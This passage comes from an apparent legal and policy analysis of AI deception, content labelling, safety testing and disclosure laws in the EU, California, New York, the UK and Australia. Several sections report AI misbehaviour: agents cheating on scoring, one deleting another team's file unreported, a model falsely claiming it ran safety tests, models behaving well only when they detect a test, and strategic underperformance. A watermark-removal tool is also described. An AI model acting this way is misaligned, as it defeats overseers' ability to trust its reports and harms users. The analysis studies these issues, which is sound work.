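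Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted the state's interest in fair elections but found that the law restricted far too much protected speech and that California could have used narrower means. The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez ruled that it conflicted with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

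These rulings don't invalidate every labelling duty. AB 2839 targeted speech about elections and required speakers to put a disclaimer on their own jokes. SB 942 applies regardless of subject and requires providers to disclose a fact about their product's output, while users choose whether to show a visible label. American courts usually give states more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures from businesses. SB 942 is therefore easier to defend in court, though a provider could still argue that its duties are too burdensome.

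The platform duties that begin in January are more vulnerable to legal challenge. Platforms could argue that California is forcing them to publish a message and regulating how they present users' posts. The state's best answer is that platforms only have to display data already in the file, not judge whether a post is deceptive. A general American version of Article 50(4) would be harder to defend, particularly if it required labels on political satire.

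### Compliance and durability

Before the EU AI Act's marking and labelling duties took effect, most image generators would not have met them. In *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice and Implications under the new EU AI Act* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used systems and found that only 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking and 18 per cent had adequate visible labels for deepfakes.

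Those figures are a baseline, and companies have had strong reasons to improve since. The European Commission (2026) listed 95 signatories to the code's section for providers by September, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and Midjourney were not listed, though they may comply by other means. Signing shows commitment, but a new test of the same 50 systems would be much better evidence of improvement.

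Marks also have to survive publication, and platforms often fail to preserve them or show them to viewers. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that several platforms had correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of 516 AI-generated posts in an audit. Meta has had a labelling programme since February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*), so a labelling policy evidently doesn't guarantee that AI-generated content is labelled.

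Watermarks survive uploads better than metadata does, but a determined person can remove them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes a tool that disrupts the parts of an image that must carry the watermark, without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking method. After this attack, the most resistant watermark tested remained detectable in only 43 per cent of images. A duty to watermark will therefore help most with content whose makers don't try to hide its origin. Professional fraudsters can remove the watermark or use a system that never adds one.

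### A video that moves between services

Suppose an advertising agency in Madrid generates a video of a famous footballer praising an energy drink. The footballer never said any of it. The agency uses an AI generator with several million users in Europe and California, crops the video to fit a phone screen and posts it on a large social network.

When the video is generated, the duties apply to the generator's provider. Article 50(2) requires a machine-readable mark and a means of detecting it. If the provider has signed the code, the video carries both signed metadata and a watermark. California also requires a hidden disclosure and the option of a visible one.

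Cropping may cut off a visible label, and the editing software may discard the metadata when it saves the file. Article 50(2) does not cover ordinary software, and the Commission treats minor cropping as standard editing even if an AI tool does it. A tool whose provider has signed the code should keep metadata it recognises. The AI Act does not directly prohibit the agency from removing marks, but doing so deliberately would probably breach the generator's terms of use.

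Article 50(4) requires the agency to label the video as a deepfake when publishing it, whether or not the hidden marks are still there. This duty applies because the agency is using AI professionally and the footage falsely appears authentic. A fan who made the same video for fun would not have this duty. SB 942 does not require either the agency or the fan to add a label.

Carrying the video does not make the social network a deployer, so Article 50(4) does not bind it. If it is one of the EU's very large platforms, it must separately reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, which may include marking deepfakes prominently. From January 2027, California will require the network to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and to display what it finds. If cropping removed the metadata and only the generator's own watermark remains, the network may have nothing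 that it must detect.

A suspicious viewer could still upload the video to the generator's free detector. This will work if the watermark survived and the viewer correctly guesses which generator made the video.

### Origin and truth

Even if every mark survives, the viewer learns only that AI made the video, not whether the footballer likes the drink. The footballer might have approved both the script and the synthetic performance. Conversely, a camera can attach valid provenance to a staged scene, and anyone can put a false caption on a real photograph. A signature shows who vouched for a file's history, but that person may be lying about what the file depicts.

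People don't always distinguish between AI-generated and false content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, regardless of whether the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

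A weather service that labels the synthetic voice in an accurate storm warning may therefore lose some of its listeners' trust. Marking rules are less of a problem for the retailer in Case B. Its chatbot's claim that a coat has almost sold out is probably too short to need a watermark, and shoppers who know that a machine wrote it still can't check the stock.

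## Testing models for deception and manipulation

Labels and notices let people know they are dealing with AI, but don't make the AI honest. Testing can detect a deceptive model before release if the developer looks for the right behaviour. Of the five legal systems, only the EU prescribes how developers of the most capable models must evaluate them. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish, but lets them choose the tests. In the United Kingdom, Australia and the rest of the United States, such testing is mostly voluntary.

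### Who has to test

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, though the article does not mention deception.

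Few companies have this duty. If the company in Case A built its companion on another developer's model, it would probably not count as a provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computing power as training the original did. The retailer and the software firm in Case B are in the same position, and the laboratory in Case D never places its model on the market.

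Most businesses whose chatbots talk to consumers therefore have no explicit statutory duty to test them for deception. They still have good reasons to do so, because the Commission, in its guidelines on banned practices, and Britain's CMA expect businesses to take precautions.

### The EU code's risk process

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies the detail that Article 55 lacks. In its Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) set out a process that signatories must complete at least once before placing a model on the EU market:

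1. Identify the systemic risks. The chapter specifies four, and the provider must look for others.
2. Analyse each risk by gathering information, testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The provider sets the criteria in advance and must include a safety margin.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, add safeguards and begin again.

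Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable in the third step. Otherwise it must first reduce them, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. Possible safeguards include monitoring the model's output, limiting access to vetted users and removing training data that could teach the model to misreport its own reasoning.

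Each company writes its own criteria, which is the weak point because a lenient company can pass its own model. But the company must justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. By the time it releases a model, it must also send the office a report explaining why the model passed.

Before release, signatories need only run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that they define themselves, for example by development stage or the number of users with access. In Case C, the engineers could therefore use the model for months before the full process was due. The model's false claims about safety tests might come to light then, because the report to the AI Office must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A test that nobody ran would have no samples, although the model could fabricate them.

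### Harmful manipulation and loss of control

Deception is relevant to two of the four specified risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other two are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations, or people who make high-stakes decisions, believe or do. It can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A model that could hold long, tailored conversations with millions of voters would be an obvious concern.

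This differs from the ban in Article 5(1)(a), under which serious harm to one person can be enough. The companion in Case A may badly harm some users without posing a systemic risk, since its audience may be small and a learned habit of lying when users say goodbye is hardly "strategic". A provider that has signed the code must still consider risks to public mental health when it looks for risks beyond the specified four.

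Samwald and colleagues list deception among the possible causes of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They define deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. A single false statement would therefore not qualify, although it would be deception in the ordinary sense. Their definition explicitly includes deliberate underperformance by a model that detects it is being evaluated.

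Case C fits much better here than under consumer law. "Others" can include the developer's own engineers, who rely on the model's reports to decide what to do with it. If the model repeatedly claims to have run tests it skipped, a signatory should treat this as evidence about loss of control.

### Abilities and tendencies

Most advanced models have the ability to write a convincing lie when a novelist asks for one. Whether a model lies to a user who has asked it to fix some software depends on its tendencies, which the code calls propensities.

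A model's ability to deceive and its tendency to deceive need different tests. To measure ability, a tester can instruct the model to mislead someone and see how well it does. To measure tendency, the tester gives the model an ordinary task in which a lie would help, without asking for one, and counts how often it lies.

The code lists both as sources of systemic risk but does not treat them equally. For the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable risk levels in terms of abilities, and they "may" add tendencies. The general rule on evaluations is also loose. It refers to a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which a company could read as permission to concentrate on abilities. (Affordances are what the model's surroundings let it do, such as using tools.)

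There is a case for putting tests of a model's abilities ahead of tests of its tendencies. Abilities limit the possible harm, because a model that cannot mislead anyone is not dangerous in this respect whatever it tends to do. Tendencies are also harder to measure, since a small change in the instructions can alter them. But the limit offers little reassurance once every leading model can deceive people well. A provider that then calls its model safe is relying mostly on the model's tendency to be honest, and it would struggle to write the detailed justification that the code requires without having measured that tendency.

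### When outsiders must evaluate the model

Besides testing the model themselves, signatories must have independent outside evaluators test it, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already qualified as a safe reference. The second is for a company that searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

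The first exception works better for abilities than for tendencies. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A new version can be less honest than the old one without being more capable, and a company that hasn't tested for honesty won't know about the change.

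Evaluators must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. They should have adequate access and enough time, with a suggested minimum under the code of 20 business days in most cases. Depending on the risk, access can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

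### Who signed, and what binds the rest

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not listed, although Meta has signed the separate code on marking AI-generated content.

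Article 55 binds every provider that places a model in this class on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers who don't follow the code must demonstrate compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter in July 2025 as a minimum standard of practice. If the AI Office agrees, a company that tests noticeably less than the signatories will have trouble showing that its methods are state of the art.

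As with the code on marking, signing brings more legal certainty but does not prove compliance.

### Voluntary testing by national institutes

Britain, the United States and Australia each have a government body that can test advanced models, but none of these bodies can compel a developer to submit one. The EU's AI Office has the power to demand access.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most visible record of testing models for deception. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of tests in areas that include autonomous behaviour and human influence. Developers give AISI unusual access as a "trusted testing partner", which lets it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and see what the underlying model can do. Both this access and the chance to test models before release depend on the developers' goodwill.

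The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also works through voluntary agreements. The government renamed it in June 2025 and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so models that mislead their users are not its main concern. CAISI sometimes works with the UK's AISI, which in July 2026 listed a joint assessment of Moonshot's model Kimi K3. In it, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

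Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. Its job is to monitor and test advanced AI and to advise the government, while existing regulators handle enforcement. The institute is much newer than the other two and has less of a testing record.

Developers may show a friendly institute things they would keep from a regulator, which is the one real advantage of voluntary testing. Its weakness is that the company most worth testing can decline.

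### The UK's plans for a statute

British ministers have discussed binding rules for the most powerful models since 2024 but have not passed any. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

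None of this requires developers to test their models. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). AISI's testing will therefore probably stay voluntary for some time.

### Cheating and deceiving

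Recent tests have measured cheating more often than lying. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

Each model attempted 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating included tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

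The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences near the top mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model's cheating rate does not measure how often it lies. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, defines reward hacking, the technical name for this behaviour, as cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Deception in the sense used here starts when a person relies on the result, so fooling software does not count, because software has no beliefs. An agent that rewrites a failing test and tells the user so has cheated without deceiving them, but if it reports that the software now works, it has done both. The model in Case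 C does much the same when it claims to have run the tests it skipped.

Gray Swan measures some forms of manipulation separately, and the scores can differ a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs and scored 17.0 per cent for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), but 30.7 per cent for dark patterns. An authority investigating a sales chatbot would learn more from the dark patterns score than from the cheating rate.

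Tests by the UK institute (AISI) come closer to measuring deception because the testers also asked the models what they had done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, over 475 runs each. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. Failing to call it wrong is not always a lie, since a model may misjudge the rules. AISI also found that models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning won't reliably expose it.

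Tests on single agents may underestimate how often agents cheat when they work in teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, though they rarely cheated alone. The EU code requires evaluations to match how a provider expects people to use the model, so a provider that sells teams of agents should test them as teams.

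### Models that recognise a test

A test is evidence of a model's behaviour elsewhere only if the model behaves similarly in both settings. Training can make its behaviour differ, because developers correct the lies they catch, and they catch most of them in tests or in situations that resemble tests. The model may then learn to be honest only where there are signs of a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat.

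Suppose a model deceives users in 20 per cent of real tasks of a certain kind, but recognises nine out of ten tests and never deceives anyone in those. Testers will then see deception in only 2 per cent of their tests. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be far below the real rate.

Until recently, there was little evidence that models deliberately underperformed on tests without being prompted. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reported in January that AISI had found that models could underperform strategically when prompted, but had no evidence yet that they attempted it spontaneously. The ability alone makes a good test result less reliable. It matters less for a bad result, because deception by a model that may suspect it is being tested is still a clear warning to its developer.

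The EU code requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations and to show that results hold outside the test environment. They can make tests more realistic, study the model's internal activity and compare test results with records of actual use. Comparison with actual use is probably the most convincing method, but it is possible only after people have started using the model.

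### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The model was more capable than its predecessors, but it was less consistently honest with users about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, 2026).

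Probably no law required this. No federal statute requires a model to meet a standard of honesty before release. California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own published framework, but that duty concerns catastrophic risk, and a model sometimes misreporting its work falls far short of catastrophe. Consumer law would have governed what OpenAI told customers about the model. OpenAI might have been liable for hiding a known defect, but it could have disclosed the problem and released the model anyway.

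The EU comes closest to blocking such a release. OpenAI has signed the code, so Measure 4.2 would have barred a release if the company had found the risk of losing control unacceptable under its own criteria. Nothing in its public explanation suggests that it reached that conclusion. Even if it had, EU law would have kept the model off the market in Europe but not in the United States.

The decision shows that a company's internal standard can be stricter than the law. Much depends on the company, because another developer with the same test results could lawfully have released the model in most of the world.

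### What a passed test establishes in law

Passing a test does not make a model lawful in any of the five legal systems. In the EU, good results help a provider show that it has met Article 55, and they support its judgement that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can still find the tests inadequate. Complying with a harmonised European standard would create a legal presumption in the provider's favour, whereas complying with the code does not.

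Careful testing counts as a precaution under the ban on harmful manipulation. It helps less in consumer law, where liability for a false claim mostly doesn't depend on how careful the company was.

Once a company has seen its model deceive people in a test, it can no longer call the behaviour unforeseeable, and its records will show when it knew. This might tempt some companies not to test for deception, but providers covered by Article 55 of the EU AI Act would be in breach if they didn't.

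A test result applies only to the version and conditions that the testers examined. In Case A, the developer of the underlying model may have tested it thoroughly and found it honest. The companion company then retrained the model by rewarding it for keeping users in conversation, so the earlier results provide almost no evidence about the retrained model.

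## Publishing safety information, and liability for false statements

Outsiders learn how a developer's model behaved in testing only if the developer shares the results. The developer can publish nothing, publish only the good results, or call the model safe without good evidence. Among the five legal systems, California has the most direct rules against these practices. SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety information, though it does not require their safety plans to be good. It also prohibits these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

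### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) distinguishes two groups:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.
- A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

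The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most companies that sell companion or sales chatbots, like those in Cases A and B, are far below it.

The law is also limited to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The crimes include theft by false pretences, so the law could cover a large enough fraud by an AI agent, but it would not cover a companion chatbot that lies to lonely users.

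### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". Among other things, it must describe how the company:

- decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces those risks, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased models from theft
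- manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The last item is the most relevant to deception, because a model can get around its overseers by lying to them. The company must review its framework every year. It can weaken the framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

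Internal use does not count as a release, nor does giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it probably did not have to produce a report on it.

Large developers have some room for selective reporting, because they only have to summarise assessments made under their frameworks. A company does not have to mention a worrying experiment that its framework did not require. But if it omits the worst result of a required assessment, the summary is probably misleading.

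### Redactions and confidential summaries

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the full text for five years but does not have to send it to the state.

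Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

### The ban on false and misleading statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban can cover statements outside the documents that the law requires, such as a blog post or an interview. A prosecutor does not have to prove an intention to deceive. Only large developers face the law's own fines.

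A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The defence fails if the developer honestly believed the statement but a reasonable developer would have checked it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the defence among the bill's late amendments.

A recent disclosure by Anthropic shows why both parts of the defence matter. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, describes an eleven-month gap in the company's automatic filters that Anthropic had not noticed earlier and that led it to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk. A company that vouched for its filters during such a gap would have made a false statement in good faith. Whether the statement was reasonable would depend on how often the company had checked the filters.

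Vague statements such as "we take loss of control seriously" are harder to disprove than specific ones such as "outside experts tested this model for three weeks". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to check. If that is right, the ban on false statements will mostly affect companies that make specific claims.

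### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a published statement is false. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

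They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The law does not mention journalists. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Staff outside the protected group can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

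### New York's RAISE Act

A similar law in New York, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended Act closely tracks SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). As in California, large frontier developers must publish frameworks and follow them. The amendment defines these developers by revenue instead of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the threshold is $500 million, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

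The two laws differ in other ways. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The state's general whistleblower law still applies. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York also gives a new state office the power to make rules. This difference may become important because the office could require more specific disclosures without new legislation.

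### What the EU's authorities and the public see

The AI Act entitles authorities to much more information than the public. Article 53 requires a provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation must explain what the model is designed to optimise for, so an authority could learn that a provider had rewarded its model for keeping users in conversation. Providers must also explain their models' capabilities and limits to businesses that build on them.

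Providers must publish a summary of the content used to train their models. This applies even to providers of open-source models without systemic risk, who are exempt from the other documentation duties.

Companies that have signed the EU's code for general-purpose models send the AI Office their full risk frameworks and model reports, but publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave sensitive commercial information out of the summaries.

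A provider breaks the EU AI Act if it gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The Act has no equivalent of SB 53's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk, so a false public assurance falls mainly under consumer law.

### California's training-data law

AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It applies to systems that they make available to Californians and that they released or substantially modified in 2022 or later, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. A few systems are exempt, such as those for security or national defence. The summary must cover where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

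The company in Case A probably has to comply with AB 2013, because retraining a model for public use makes it a developer under that law. If it trained the companion on old conversations, it would have to describe those conversations. But a reward is not data, so the company would not have to disclose that it rewarded the model for keeping people online.

| Law | Who must disclose | What the public sees | What authorities receive |
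|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Frameworks and transparency reports | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers active in New York, with more duties for large ones | Frameworks and transparency reports | Filings with the new office; incident reports |
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties where there is systemic risk | Summary of training content; sometimes summaries of risk reports | Technical documentation on request; full risk reports from code signatories |
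| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for Californians | Summary of training data | Nothing beyond the public summary |

### The United Kingdom and Australia

Neither country requires developers to publish safety frameworks or test results. At a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted in May 2024, leading developers, including Google, promised to publish safety frameworks, but the promise is not legally binding. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the usual summary of the model's tests about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its promise.

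The general rules against misleading people in trade still cover some false assurances about safety, even when the risk isn't catastrophic. In Australia, a company can breach section 18 by staying silent about a problem that customers would reasonably expect it to mention.

### A published plan and a good plan

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks but sets no safety standard itself. Each developer decides which tests to run, what results are good enough and how much risk to accept.

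Suppose one developer promises outside testing before every release but skips it for one release in ten, while another promises only to "consider" outside testing and never arranges any. Only the first has broken the law, so a cautious lawyer would advise the next developer to promise less.

Anthropic has two separate policies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how it manages extreme risks. Anthropic describes this policy as voluntary and free to go beyond what the law requires. It wrote the second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

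Even if Calvin is right, the framework may comply with SB 53. The law requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, and a company can describe a process that leaves most decisions to its managers.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which discusses a 2026 revision of the voluntary policy, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. Modest promises have some merit, because an honest framework at least lets readers see how little the company has promised.

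### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* in August 2026. The risks it assessed included misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, arguing that severe, undetected misalignment was very unlikely to pervade its models' behaviour. It also listed limitations, including the possibility that its models recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes.

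Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

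This shortfall probably does not breach SB 53. Anthropic produces its risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is voluntary, whereas SB 53 enforces the compliance framework. A weak risk report would breach that framework only if the framework had promised a better one. The duty to publish transparency reports does not cover the shortfall either, because a company can accurately summarise an unconvincing assessment.

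The ban on false statements is a more plausible basis for a case because it also applies to voluntary documents. But a prosecutor could hardly prove that the low rating was false when the report's critics also thought it was probably right. The rating could still be misleading if Anthropic exaggerated the strength of its evidence, but the published limitations make that harder to argue.

The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version are a bigger problem, because they led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the public version was misleading by omission, but would have to show that the difference was material. Anthropic could reply that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for withholding the examples. The case looks weak based on what is public.

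A claim that a model is below a stated threshold is easier to test than a claim that risk is low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That judgment is far short of proof that a statement was false. However, METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and repeated criticism could make later statements harder to defend as reasonable.

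In the EU, a company can breach its duty to assess systemic risks under Article 55 through inadequate reasoning alone. The AI Office could reject an argument as too weak even if its conclusion is true. It would look mainly at the documents Anthropic had submitted, which may differ from the public report.

### How much developers should disclose

The best argument for disclosure is that outsiders can check a company's reasoning only if they can see the evidence. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that developers mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Independent scientists also have less to gain than company staff from faster development. If evaluators publish their evidence, readers can tell whether they did their job well or were too lenient with the company.

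Published commitments are also harder to abandon. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would stop developers from quietly dropping their safety practices as competition grew.

The case against disclosure is strongest for technical detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. If faster development is dangerous, publishing that evidence could add to the risk being assessed. Details of safeguards can help attackers, and published test scenarios can end up in training data, so later models may learn to recognise them.

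Disclosure can also put honest companies at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several embarrassing admissions in Anthropic's August report, including that the company had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A company that investigates less has fewer such problems to report and may look safer.

These objections justify keeping some evidence from the public, but not from regulators. The EU's approach is better here, because the AI Office can demand the details a company leaves out of its public summary. California should at least require large developers to give the state unredacted versions of the documents they publish. The state would need to protect them well, since a leak would help both competitors and attackers.

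### Case C: passing on a model's false report

The developer in Case C has not released its model, so it does not have to publish a transparency report yet. It must still send the state summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use. Suppose the company writes in one of these summaries that the model passed tests for catastrophic risk, because the model's output to the engineers indicated that it had. The statement is false, even though everyone at the company believes it.

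The company acted in good faith, but it would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. Public tests have already shown that models cheat on tasks and do not report it. The engineers could also have checked whether the test records existed. Relying only on the model's report would be careless for a company of this size.

The good-faith defence also applies only to statements. If the company promised in its framework to run those tests before extensive internal use, it has failed to follow the framework, and SB 53 has no good-faith exception for that. An engineer responsible for managing these risks who discovers the missing tests can report the failure to the attorney general, even if the company would prefer to correct its records quietly.

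## Reporting an incident in which a model deceives

When a model deceives the company that built it, outsiders usually find out only if the company tells them. A narrow clause in SB 53 can require a frontier developer to report such deception to California even if nobody gets hurt. The EU's reporting rules mostly apply only after serious harm. Three incidents in July 2026 show how much falls outside both sets of rules.

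### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The text enacted by the California Legislature lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's output.)
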